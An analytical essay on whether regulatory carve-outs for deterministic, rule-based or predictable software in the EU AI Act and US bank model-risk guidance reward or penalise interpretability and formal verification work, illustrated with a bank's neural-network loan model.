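# Do regulatory exemptions for predictable systems reward or penalize interpretability work?

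## What counts as a predictable system, and how can a rule exempt one?

Many regulations treat software more lightly when it is simple, follows fixed rules or always gives the same output for the same input. The usual reasoning is that people can foresee what such software will do, so it needs less supervision. Such provisions appear in EU law on artificial intelligence, in American bank supervision and medical-device law, and in safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants. An exemption, or carve-out, removes a class of systems from a rule's scope or from some of its duties.

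Trained models fit these provisions badly. Instead of writing rules, developers run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs match a body of examples. They then have to find out how the resulting model works. Interpretability work aims to explain why a model produces its outputs, and formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a model has a stated property. If developers could use either to move a trained model into a legal category with lighter duties, the exemption would help pay for the work. If that category admits only systems that were simple from the start, a firm that wants the exemption would do better to buy simpler software.

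### A bank's loan model

A bank might score loan applicants with a neural network. The network takes in a few dozen facts about each applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and returns an estimated probability of default. It processes these facts through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum and passes on the result. The network learns the weights from records of past loans. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that machine learning lets lenders assess people with thin credit files, but also makes disclosure duties less meaningful in practice.

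The bank's engineers might study the network without changing its weights. Wells Fargo has tried something similar. The trade-press report *Wells touts new explainability technique for AI credit models* describes a research team there that began using a new method to explain neural networks, hoping to apply more complex models to credit decisions.

They might instead simplify the network by retraining it under constraints that keep its behaviour familiar. The credit bureau Equifax sells a score built this way. According to its *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring*, the company constrains its network to be monotonic, meaning that the score can move in only one direction as a given factor rises, and uses this property to derive the reasons it gives each consumer. The loss of accuracy can be small. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* reports a constrained credit model that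 did worse only in the second decimal place, but warns that misclassifying even a small share of loans can cost a lender a good deal.

Or they might replace it, traditionally with a logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Rule extraction goes further and substitutes explicit rules that imitate the trained model's behaviour.

### Five properties that rules run together

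A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and the internal state are the same. It is rule-based if it runs on explicit rules that people wrote, and traceable if it leaves a record that lets someone later follow the steps that led to an output. People understand a system when they can correctly explain why it produces its outputs. A system is formally verified for a particular property when someone has proved that the property holds for every input in a defined set.

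A system is predictable if a person can say in advance, within stated limits, what it will do on new inputs. Any of the five properties may help with this, but none guarantees it. The table shows how predictability and these properties can occur separately in four kinds of software the bank could use.

| System | Deterministic | Rule-based | Traceable | Understood | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
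| Hand-written rule engine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it logs which rules applied | Usually, though thousands of interacting rules can defeat a reader | Feasible, if someone does the proof |
| Logistic regression | Yes | No, training sets the weights | Yes, each factor adds a visible amount | Largely | Easy for simple properties, since the sign of a weight gives a factor's direction |
| Neural network with fixed settings | Yes, given the same hardware, software and batch size | No | Yes, but the record is a mass of arithmetic | In part at best | Possible for narrow properties |
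| Language model that samples its words | No, unless the operator controls both the sampling and the serving system | No | Prompts, outputs and tool calls, if logged | In small part | Not for its general behaviour |

Logistic regression is an awkward case for anyone drafting a regulation. It is a trained model, so it fails a test that requires hand-written rules, yet it can be easier for a loan officer to understand than many rule engines.

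### Why repeatable does not mean understood

Language models give the clearest demonstration, because engineers have recently made them deterministic and we can see the effect. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. In practice, answers still vary at a setting called temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token and chance should play no part.

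In September 2025, Horace He traced nondeterminism in language models to the way servers batch requests, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can change with the number of other people using it at the same time, although the server would produce identical results if it received identical traffic.

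He tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed. When he switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

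The fix slows processing. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) found a larger slowdown in live serving, where a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. The slowdown has since shrunk. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15 to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant method, which it achieves by controlling the shapes of the computations and keeping the fast kernels.

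Kernels and batches are only part of the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates the randomness of sampling, which an operator can handle by fixing the random-number generator's seed, from the numerical variation that He's kernels address. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how reusing stored computation from earlier prompts can change an answer even when the server handles one request at a time. According to *Vosti* (2026), determinism has to hold across the whole serving system.

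This engineering did not change the model's weights or show anyone why the model favours "Queens". An engineer still has to run the model to find out what it will write about another physicist. Ordinary software can also be deterministic but impossible to predict without running it. People wrote every step of a cryptographic hash function, the kind of routine that scrambles stored passwords, but they designed it so that nobody can anticipate the output without doing the calculation. Conversely, a loan score with random noise of at most one point is not deterministic, but a bank that understands the rest of the formula can predict the score to within a point.

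Repeated runs can also make a system look more predictable than it is. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) compared repeated runs of language-model agents, which look things up and take actions through software tools, on invented financial tasks. One agent reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases in a data-repair task, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Faced with a negative trade price, it chose "quarantine" in all three runs but called a tool to alert a human in only one. Some of the agreement may be spurious, since the test software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not read a decision. Agreement also depends on the number of runs. If a system gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only about 43% of the time. Nor does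 agreement show that a decision is correct, since "a constant wrong answer has perfect agreement" (Khatchadourian, 2026).

The loan network is easier to make deterministic because it does not sample. At most, the last digits of a score will shift with batch size, and the bank can prevent that by fixing its settings. An exemption that required only determinism would therefore cover the network before anyone had studied it. If the exemption required hand-written rules instead, the network would not qualify, however well the engineers came to understand it.

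Traceability also falls short of understanding. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. EU data-protection law entitled the customer to meaningful information about the logic involved. The court held that handing over an algorithm would not be a concise and intelligible explanation, and according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, even a detailed step-by-step account would not be enough. The court suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is sensible, but a bank can work it out by changing one input and running the network again, without knowing what happens inside it.

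### What interpretability and verification produce

Interpretability work produces explanations of models, and the evidence for them varies in strength. Post-hoc explanations, which take less work to produce, are accounts of an output made after the fact and may not match the model's actual computation. SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method, estimates how much each input contributed to an output. The IE University researchers used it to compare their two credit models and found that both relied on largely the same factors, including income and loan term. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the trained network's internal computations. In the bank's case, it might find a group of units that responds to high debt combined with a recent missed payment, and engineers could test the finding by switching those units off and checking how the scores change. Both approaches produce claims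 about the model that a person must judge, and a claim may be right for most applicants but wrong for an unusual one.

Formal verification takes a precise property and produces a proof, a counterexample, or no answer because the computation ran too long. Monotonicity is a good property to verify in credit scoring. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) explains that, by economic logic, higher debts and more missed payments should raise the predicted risk of default. If f is the predicted risk, monotonicity in debt means that f(x) ≤ f(x′) for every pair of possible applicants x and x′ who are alike except that x′ has more debt. Testing real applicants cannot establish this, because a violation may lie between the samples, and *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) argues for checking all possible inputs for this reason. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026)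 shows that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity takes as much computation as checking that small changes to its input cannot change its answer, so existing solvers will work for both. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) builds the check into training. Lenders can verify other properties the same way. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) applies proof to whether a model treats people alike across race, gender or age.

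A proof of this kind covers only the stated property. A network that gave every applicant the same score would pass the monotonicity check. No one needs to understand the network to obtain the proof, since the solver works through the arithmetic without explaining why the weights have the values they do. The bank could therefore have a verified model that it does not understand, or be unable to prove anything about a model it understands fairly well.

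### The forms a carve-out can take

The bluntest way to exempt a system is to leave it out of a definition. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, sets out how banks should test and oversee their models. Its definition of "model" excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A plain rule engine can therefore be exempt, but the loan network is covered because it is statistical, and studying it does not change that. The regulators mention "interpretability measures" as one way to validate a model that the guidance already covers. The EU AI Act also sets its scope by defining "AI system".

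A system in a lower risk tier stays within the rule but faces lighter requirements. Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), how rigorously a bank should validate a model depends on the risk tier it assigns to that model. The regulator expects higher risk from complex models that are hard to explain in non-technical terms, or whose output is hard to anticipate from the input. Better understanding of the loan network could therefore plausibly count in its favour, although the network would remain as complex as before. The Prudential Regulation Authority also trusts determinism less than its American counterparts do. It asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex deterministic rules that fall outside its definition of a model, if those rules materially affect business decisions.

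A regulator grants certification credit when it accepts one kind of evidence in place of another required activity, as aviation regulators do. For example, a bank supervisor might accept a proof of monotonicity and waive some of the tests on sample applicants. The bank saves only the work that the proof replaces, but it can estimate that saving beforehand.

A safe harbour protects those who meet stated conditions from liability or enforcement. A legislature could, for example, shield a lender from penalties over an unforeseen error if the lender had examined its network to a set standard before using it. Shifting the burden of proof is a milder device. A rejected applicant who sues would ordinarily have to show that the score was unlawful. The law could instead make the lender show that the score was lawful, unless the lender can explain how its model reaches a score. Both devices are worth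 little to a firm that does not expect to end up in court.

Exclusion from a definition generally depends on what a system is, while the other forms of exemption can also depend on what its owner knows or can prove. If the bank's engineers leave the weights alone, they can change only what the bank knows or can prove. Can understanding a trained model change its legal category without changing the model? And if it can, are the duties avoided worth the cost of the work, when the bank could have replaced the network with a rule engine instead?

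## Does understanding a trained model take it outside the EU AI Act?

Even if the bank's engineers came to understand their loan network completely, EU law would still put it in the same category. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies software by how people built it and what they intend it to do. The Act's heavier duties apply to the network only if it is an "AI system" and its use is "high-risk". The bank can sometimes avoid the "AI system" label by switching to simpler software, but it is unclear how simple the software has to be.

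### How the Act defines an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may keep learning after release, but it does not have to. Recital 12, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", where "natural persons" means humans. Neither passage mentions whether anyone can explain or predict the outputs, so a deterministic network whose weights never change can still be an AI system.

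The answer depends largely on the word "infers" in the Act's definition of an AI system. On a narrow reading, a system infers when it works out an output from an input. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission reads the word more broadly, taking the Act's phrase "infers how to" to refer to the building phase, when the system acquires its method of producing outputs. Recital 12 names machine learning and approaches that reason from human-encoded knowledge as the two families of technique that make this possible.

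The Commission adds that a system can have a defining characteristic during development and lack it in use. The loan network got its weights from records of past loans, so it met the test during training. If engineers later work out what the weights do, that does not change how the network was trained.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and gives no exhaustive list of systems that meet the definition or fall outside it.

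### Traceable systems that stay in

Being able to follow a system's every step does not take it outside the Act either. The Commission gives the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Programmers encoded doctors' knowledge as rules, and the program combined those rules to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Such a system learns nothing from data, and with enough time, a person can trace any diagnosis back to the rules behind it. The Commission still counts it as an AI system because it reasons from encoded knowledge.

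This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for human-written rules. Data Protection Report, a legal blog that reviewed an earlier draft of the guidelines, points out that recital 12 excludes systems whose rules were defined by people alone but includes expert systems, whose rules people also define. It argues that the Commission's draft made this contradiction worse. One way to reconcile the two is to look at what the program does with its rules. A rule engine that refuses every applicant with an income below a set figure only carries out an instruction, whereas an expert system chains many rules together and can reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. The Commission's references to deductive engines and chaining fit this reading, but the Commission does not make the distinction explicitly.

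Legislators have since confirmed that expert systems can be AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and added a list of AI types for the bodies that certify systems. One entry covers symbolic AI, expert systems and knowledge-based systems.

### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission describes several kinds of software that may infer "in a narrow manner" but fall outside the definition. One kind aids mathematical optimisation and simulation. For example, a weather service might train a model to approximate how clouds form, then feed the results into an established physics model to speed up forecasts. A satellite operator might use machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission excludes such systems because their adjustments improve computational performance without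 changing how the system makes decisions. These are trained models, so the exclusion goes further than recital 12's reference to human-written rules suggests.

Basic data processing also falls outside the Act. The Commission defines this as software that follows fixed instructions without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of its life cycle, such as a database query for everyone who bought a product last month. Sales dashboards and other tools that only describe data are excluded too.

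Classical heuristics use experience-based rules to find a good enough answer. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches ahead with the minimax algorithm, which assumes that each side will choose its best move, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. The program needs no training data, but it can easily surprise its programmers, who would have to run the search to know what it will play. Data Protection Report describes the chess computer behind the example as ground-breaking and highly complex. A hard-to-predict chess program therefore falls outside the Act while a traceable medical expert system falls within it, which is hard to explain if the line is meant to exempt predictable software.

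The last exclusion covers simple prediction systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. The Commission's examples are forecasting a share price from its historical average, tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and the time needed to resolve a customer's complaint from the average of past resolution times.

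### Is logistic regression an AI system?

Lenders care about this question because logistic regression is the traditional way to score borrowers. The dispute comes from one badly written sentence. In it, the Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods" and names linear and logistic regression as examples.

Data Protection Report read the same sentence in the draft as suggesting that regression itself could fall out of scope. It said the effect on the financial industry could be huge, since many credit and insurance systems would fall outside the Act, but cautioned that courts and regulators might not follow the guidelines. The Commission writes that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use can be a sign of this. That gives some support to Data Protection Report's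 reading, since lenders have used logistic regression for many years.

Read literally, though, the sentence excludes software that speeds up or approximates regression, whereas a bank's scorecard is itself a regression. It is fitted to labelled records of who repaid, and the Commission elsewhere describes learning from labelled examples as a standard form of machine learning. A fitted scorecard also does not meet the Commission's description of basic data processing, which allows no learning at any stage. The guidelines thus use that term both for systems that learn and for systems that never do.

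The exclusion for simple prediction does not clearly cover logistic regression. The phrase "basic statistical learning rule" could include it, but all the examples are averages or similarly trivial estimates. Under the wording of Article 3(1), a regression trained to score consumers is probably an AI system. A bank could reasonably argue otherwise, but a court might not agree. According to Data Protection Report, breaches of the high-risk duties can cost up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover.

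### If the bank explains the network and keeps it

Even if the engineers identified what every unit in the loan network does and could predict the score it gives any applicant, the network would still count as an AI system under the Act. This is about as certain as anything in the Act, because the network derived its method from data and no exclusion depends on how well anyone understands a system.

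A proof does not change the system's legal category either, though the bank learns something valuable if a solver shows that more debt never lowers the predicted risk. Retraining the network under a monotonic constraint, as Equifax does with its credit score, also leaves the category unchanged, because training still sets the weights within the limits of the constraint.

### If the bank replaces the network with extracted rules

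Now suppose the bank extracts a few dozen rules that closely imitate the network, and replaces the network with them. One rule might refuse anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income and who missed a payment in the last six months. Whether such rules can imitate a network that closely is a technical question for later.

The software now in use looks just like a hand-written rule engine. Renda and Engler (2023) foresaw this in *What's in a name?* while legislators were still negotiating the definition. They warned that if the Act covered only machine learning, developers could avoid it by translating trained models into step-by-step code. They added that a model already in use is often hard to distinguish from a traditional formula.

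The final text makes it harder to leave the Act's scope this way. People did not "solely" define the extracted rules, because the network learned the thresholds and combinations from the loan data. The Commission's description of basic data processing also excludes systems that use learning at any stage, and this one used it during development. The replacement is therefore probably still an AI system. This is less certain than the result for the explained network, because the Commission does not discuss extracted rules and a court might give more weight to the software in use.

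The answer becomes less clear as people write more of the rules themselves. Credit officers might study the extracted rules, reject some, and write a lending policy that combines the rest with their own judgement. At some point they have defined the rules themselves, but the guidelines do not indicate where. The bank would have its best case for falling outside the Act if its officers wrote a policy from scratch after learning from the network which factors matter. Interpretability work would then have helped the bank avoid the Act, but only because the bank gave up the trained model.

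A regulator also cannot tell from a list of rules whether a person or a network chose the figure of 45%. The evidence would be in the bank's development records, so a bank that carefully documents how it extracted its rules creates evidence that they should stay within the Act.

### If a simple rule does as well as the network

In the third case, the bank leaves the network unchanged and finds that a simple statistical rule performs equally well. If the Commission's wording on simple prediction means what it appears to mean, the network falls outside the definition, because the test is whether a basic rule can match its performance. This is the only case in which a finding about an unchanged model could change its category.

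The bank should not count on its loan network falling outside the Act. If "basic statistical learning rule" means an average, as in the examples, no useful loan network can qualify. Where 5% of borrowers default, the average rule assigns every applicant a risk of 0.05, with a mean squared error of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Because this rule does not distinguish good applicants from bad ones, a network that did no better would be worthless to the lender.

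If the phrase includes logistic regression, the exclusion could matter a great deal, because differences in performance between credit models can be small. But the Commission does not specify which measure of performance to use, how close the match must be, or which applicants to test on. Two models with the same average error may refuse different people. Article 3(1) also does not make performance a condition, so a court could disregard this part of the guidelines. The category might change, but this is the least certain of the three results.

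Even if the network did move outside the Act, the bank would not have needed to understand how it works. An analyst can fit a regression to the same loan records and compare its errors with the network's in an afternoon, without looking inside the network. A bank that learns that a simple rule works well enough also has little reason to keep running a neural network.

### Evasion through the choice of technique

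Critics of narrow definitions predicted this kind of manoeuvring. In 2021 and 2022, the EU's member states were considering a definition of AI that covered fewer techniques. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, responded in *Wired* on 2 March 2022 with *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*. She objected to limiting the term to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning that people ordinarily regard as intelligent, because a company could then escape oversight by picking a technique outside the definition and still make the same decisions about the same people. According to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she also warned that too broad a definition "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system. Or third."

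Haataja and Bryson (2023) developed the argument in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, when the Parliament proposed further duties. They wrote that every extra burden encourages firms to pretend that their systems are not "intelligent". They wanted the same diligence for any system that might decide something life-changing, whether it uses "Excel macros, large language models, or steam-punk clockwork". Renda and Engler agreed that simple software can do serious harm, citing programs that discriminated by race and gender as far back as the 1970s. They also noted that a linear regression is as opaque as a neural network to a refused applicant who gets no explanation.

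The usual reply is that a broad definition covers ordinary software. Barczentewicz (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, argued that the Commission's original proposal would regulate a wide array of programs at significant cost to the European economy. The International Center for Law & Economics, which published a later brief of his, warned of "a law governing all software" (ICLE, 2022). Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) suggests that the wording legislators finally adopted could still cover nearly all software if "infers" is read very broadly, though it finds that the preamble helps rule some out.

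Renda and Engler's answer was that meeting the definition does not by itself bring heavy duties, because those apply only to high-risk uses, which the Commission expected to account for less than 10% of AI systems. This largely resolves the worry about word processors and spreadsheets, but it does not help a small lender with a hand-written scorecard. That use is on the high-risk list, so the lender would face the full set of duties under a broad definition. Bryson would accept that result, since the scorecard is used to decide who gets a loan. Barczentewicz's concern about cost is strongest in cases like this one.

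The definition in force is a compromise. It covers how a system is built, which makes it harder to disguise a trained model as ordinary code, but a lender can still avoid the Act by writing simple rules by hand. The resulting system may be less accurate, which was Renda and Engler's other objection to narrow definitions, and the lender has no reason to pay for interpretability work. Bryson has nonetheless come to support the law as a whole, if not necessarily its definition, and calls the Act "a rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025).

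### Why the exemption from high-risk status does not help

A loan network that counts as an AI system may still avoid the heavier duties if its use is not high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness. Article 6(3) lets a provider, roughly the firm that develops a system or has it developed, exempt a listed system that does only a minor task. The system must either perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, check for patterns in past human decisions, or prepare for a later assessment.

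The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would allow sorting school applications by grade level to count as a narrow procedural task, but not giving each applicant a score. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) dates the draft to 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case cannot count as merely preparatory. Having a loan officer approve each score would not change the category of the bank's system, because human involvement alone is not enough. Splitting the network into modules would not change it either, because the Commission would assess the combined system.

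Evidence from interpretability or verification plays no part in this exemption. According to the Commission, a system need only meet one of the four conditions, and no separate risk assessment takes place. A bank therefore cannot offer a proof of fairness or monotonicity as grounds for an exemption. An earlier version, the Parliament's 2023 proposal, might have allowed this. As Haataja and Bryson describe it, a provider could have argued that its system posed no significant risk of harm, given the harm's severity and probability, and notified the authorities in a one-page letter. Evidence about how a model works could have supported that argument. Haataja and Bryson opposed the idea because it gave too much latitude to firms that preferred not to comply.

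Article 6(3) itself also rules out an exemption for the loan network. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as economic situation or reliability. The loan network does this when it scores a consumer's creditworthiness.

A change of purpose, by contrast, can take the same weights out of the high-risk category. Under the Commission's draft, a system that scores companies from their business data is not high-risk, and neither is one used only to assess people for leisure or travel loans. Fraud detection is also exempt. If the bank built a separate tool to tell applicants how their answers may affect their chances, the Commission would not treat that tool as high-risk as long as it played no part in the credit assessment. The network whose behaviour the tool describes would still be high-risk.

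### Transparency as a duty

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the firms that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. For example, an applicant who believes that a bank's refusal has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The legislature treats opacity as a risk to reduce in systems already classified as high-risk. The preamble to the omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and a lack of transparency among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

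Interpretability work can therefore make compliance cheaper or more convincing, but this reward is limited because neither article requires anyone to identify the network's internal computations. A bank might satisfy an applicant with the kind of what-if answer that the Court of Justice suggested in the phone-contract case. This gives companies an incentive to buy explanations that users and customers can follow, but these may reveal little about how the network will treat an unusual case.

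The Act also slightly relaxes its data requirements for high-risk systems developed without training a model. Article 10, as the omnibus restates it, sets quality standards for training, validation and testing data, but for these systems the standards apply only to the testing data. This would help an expert system but not a trained network whose workings have been explained. It probably would not help rules extracted from such a network either, because developing them involved training.

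### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The omnibus left Articles 3(1), 6(3), 13 and 86 unchanged but postponed most of the duties. The high-risk requirements now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) lists credit among the uses affected. Systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, have until 2 August 2028. The legislature gave late technical standards as a main reason for the delay. The definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025, because the Act's prohibitions depend on it.

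The delay covers Article 13. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply, so it is doubtful whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. In the meantime, she still has the right to an explanation under data-protection law that the court upheld in that case. Data-protection law and the EU Product Liability Directive also apply to software outside the AI Act.

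The omnibus narrows the meaning of "safety component", so that AI which only assists users or improves performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also moves machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements to a separate regime. Providers that rely on Article 6(3) must still register their systems in an EU database, but with fewer details than before. Cooley reports that the Commission had proposed dropping this registration, but the Parliament and the member states refused. All these changes concern a system's function or paperwork, not how well anyone understands the system.

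The transitional rule may matter more to the bank. A high-risk system already in service when the requirements begin stays outside the Act, apart from its prohibitions, until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Data Protection Report noted that under the original rule, unchanged systems could remain outside the high-risk requirements indefinitely. If the bank starts using its network in November 2027, it can study the network for years without triggering those requirements. But its engineers might discover that some applicants' predicted risk falls as their debts rise. Retraining the network to correct this might count as a significant change and trigger all the requirements at once, whereas leaving the fault in place would not.

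## What happens when US rules exempt deterministic software?

As in the EU, explaining the loan network does not take it outside the American guidance on bank models. The explanation can still help the bank justify the network under that guidance.

### How the definition of a model narrowed

From 2011 until April 2026, examiners worked from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques ..." to turn data into quantitative estimates. Almost any formula applies a mathematical technique, so a bank could rarely be sure that a calculation was not a model. The agencies also called spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves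 "particularly prone to model risk" and wanted rigorous controls even on the more qualitative methods that did not count as models.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that text with SR 26-2, the revised guidance on model risk. A model must now be "complex", and the definition no longer mentions mathematical theories, techniques or assumptions. The agencies also excluded simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets, along with deterministic rule-based processes and software that have "no statistical, economic, or financial theories underpinning their design or use".

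Software must be deterministic to qualify for the second exclusion, but determinism alone is not enough. A program that reports every cash deposit above $10,000 because the law requires it fits the exclusion well, since nobody needed a theory to choose the threshold. If analysts had instead chosen $8,200 because past money-laundering cases clustered above that figure, the program would be just as deterministic and easy to read, but its design would be based on statistics.

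The agencies describe sound practices for systems that count as models. The bank tests the model, usually validates it before first use, has independent experts challenge it, and compares its predictions with what later happens. SR 26-2 is less demanding than the 2011 guidance, in which the agencies told banks to review every model at least once a year and wrote of "supervisory expectations". It sets no review interval, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank therefore gains less by getting a system out of scope than it would have under the 2011 text.

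### Where four of the bank's systems fall

The table applies SR 26-2 to four systems that a large bank might run.

| System | Within SR 26-2? | Deciding point | What better understanding changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule engine | No, if law or plain policy supplies the rules | No theory behind the design or use | Nothing |
| Scorecard fitted by logistic regression | Very probably | Statistics set the weights | Validation, but not scope |
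| Rules extracted from a neural network | Probably, if they output an estimate of risk | Statistics underpin the design | Validation, and the replacement is also less complex |
| Language-model agent | No | The agencies left out generative and agentic AI | Nothing under SR 26-2 |

The rule engine is harder to classify when its rules are based on data. If credit officers refuse anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income because the bank's own records show more defaults above that level, the exclusion no longer clearly applies. The bank could still argue that a yes-or-no rule falls outside the main definition because it is not complex and produces no quantitative estimate. That argument seems right for a single threshold but is much less convincing for several hundred interacting rules that together sort borrowers into grades of risk.

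Scorecards raise the opposite problem, because a scorecard in daily use can look like simple arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper. An applicant might start with 600 points, lose 40 for a recent missed payment and 25 for high debts, and gain 15 for a long spell in one job, which makes 550. But the 40-point deduction comes from a regression fitted to thousands of past loans, and the agencies state that their principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models". A bank might still argue that a scorecard with ten factors is not "complex", a word that the agencies do not define. Excluding scorecards on that basis would be odd, since credit scoring is among the oldest uses of statistics in banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, withdrew the agency's separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, so a scorecard outside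 SR 26-2 would also lack the specific guidance it once had.

The US text is clearer than the EU's about rules extracted from the loan network. The rules are deterministic, like exempt software, but the exclusion also requires that no theory underpin the design. Because a statistical procedure chose the thresholds, the rules do not appear to qualify. The bank has a stronger argument that the rules are less complex than the network. The agencies write that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and with the number or importance of its assumptions, and they match the rigour of testing to complexity and to how much the model matters to the business. Replacing a network of thousands of weights with thirty rules could therefore justify lighter validation, though the guidance would still apply. The EU AI Act does not scale its requirements this way for a high-risk credit model.

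The guidance excludes the language-model agent, but the agent may supply inputs to models the guidance covers. For example, it might read applicants' payslips and pass an income figure to the scorecard. Sound practice includes critically assessing the scorecard's inputs, so the validators would have to find out how often the agent misreads a payslip, but not why.

### Why the agencies left out generative AI

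In a footnote to the definition, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They do not claim that such models are predictable or low in risk, which distinguishes this exclusion from the one for rule-based software. The OCC said in its bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for public information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

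A bank still has to control the tools that the guidance omits. According to the same footnote, it should use its own risk management and governance to determine the right controls for them. The agencies can act against unsafe practices whether or not a system counts as a model, and the laws against discrimination in lending also apply either way. Stanley (2026) made this point to bankers in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, two months after the guidance appeared. Examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

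On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call AI. The OCC (2026) directs the framework mainly at generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already applies to the rest. It suggests that banks classify a use by its potential consequences, the power given to the software and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

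That example seems to conflict with the April guidance, SR 26-2, which can exclude a hand-written program that moves money because it is rule-based. Seven months later, the OCC used the same kind of program to illustrate high risk. The two documents can be reconciled, because model risk is the risk of relying on a bad estimate, and a payment program may estimate nothing. Still, the example shows that an exemption from model risk guidance is weak evidence that software is safe.

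### Do the easier models carry more duties?

SR 26-2 covers the bank's scorecard but excludes both its plain rule engine, which is easier to understand, and its language-model agent, which is harder. A critic could fairly complain that the regulators have kept their detailed guidance for models that a bank has some hope of interpreting, while leaving out simpler and more opaque systems.

The complaint describes the scope correctly, except that the loan network is also in scope, even though its engineers understand it only partly at best. The agencies separated generative AI from other AI, which only roughly matches the division between opaque and interpretable models. A large neural network that detects fraud stays in scope, however opaque, as long as it is neither generative nor agentic.

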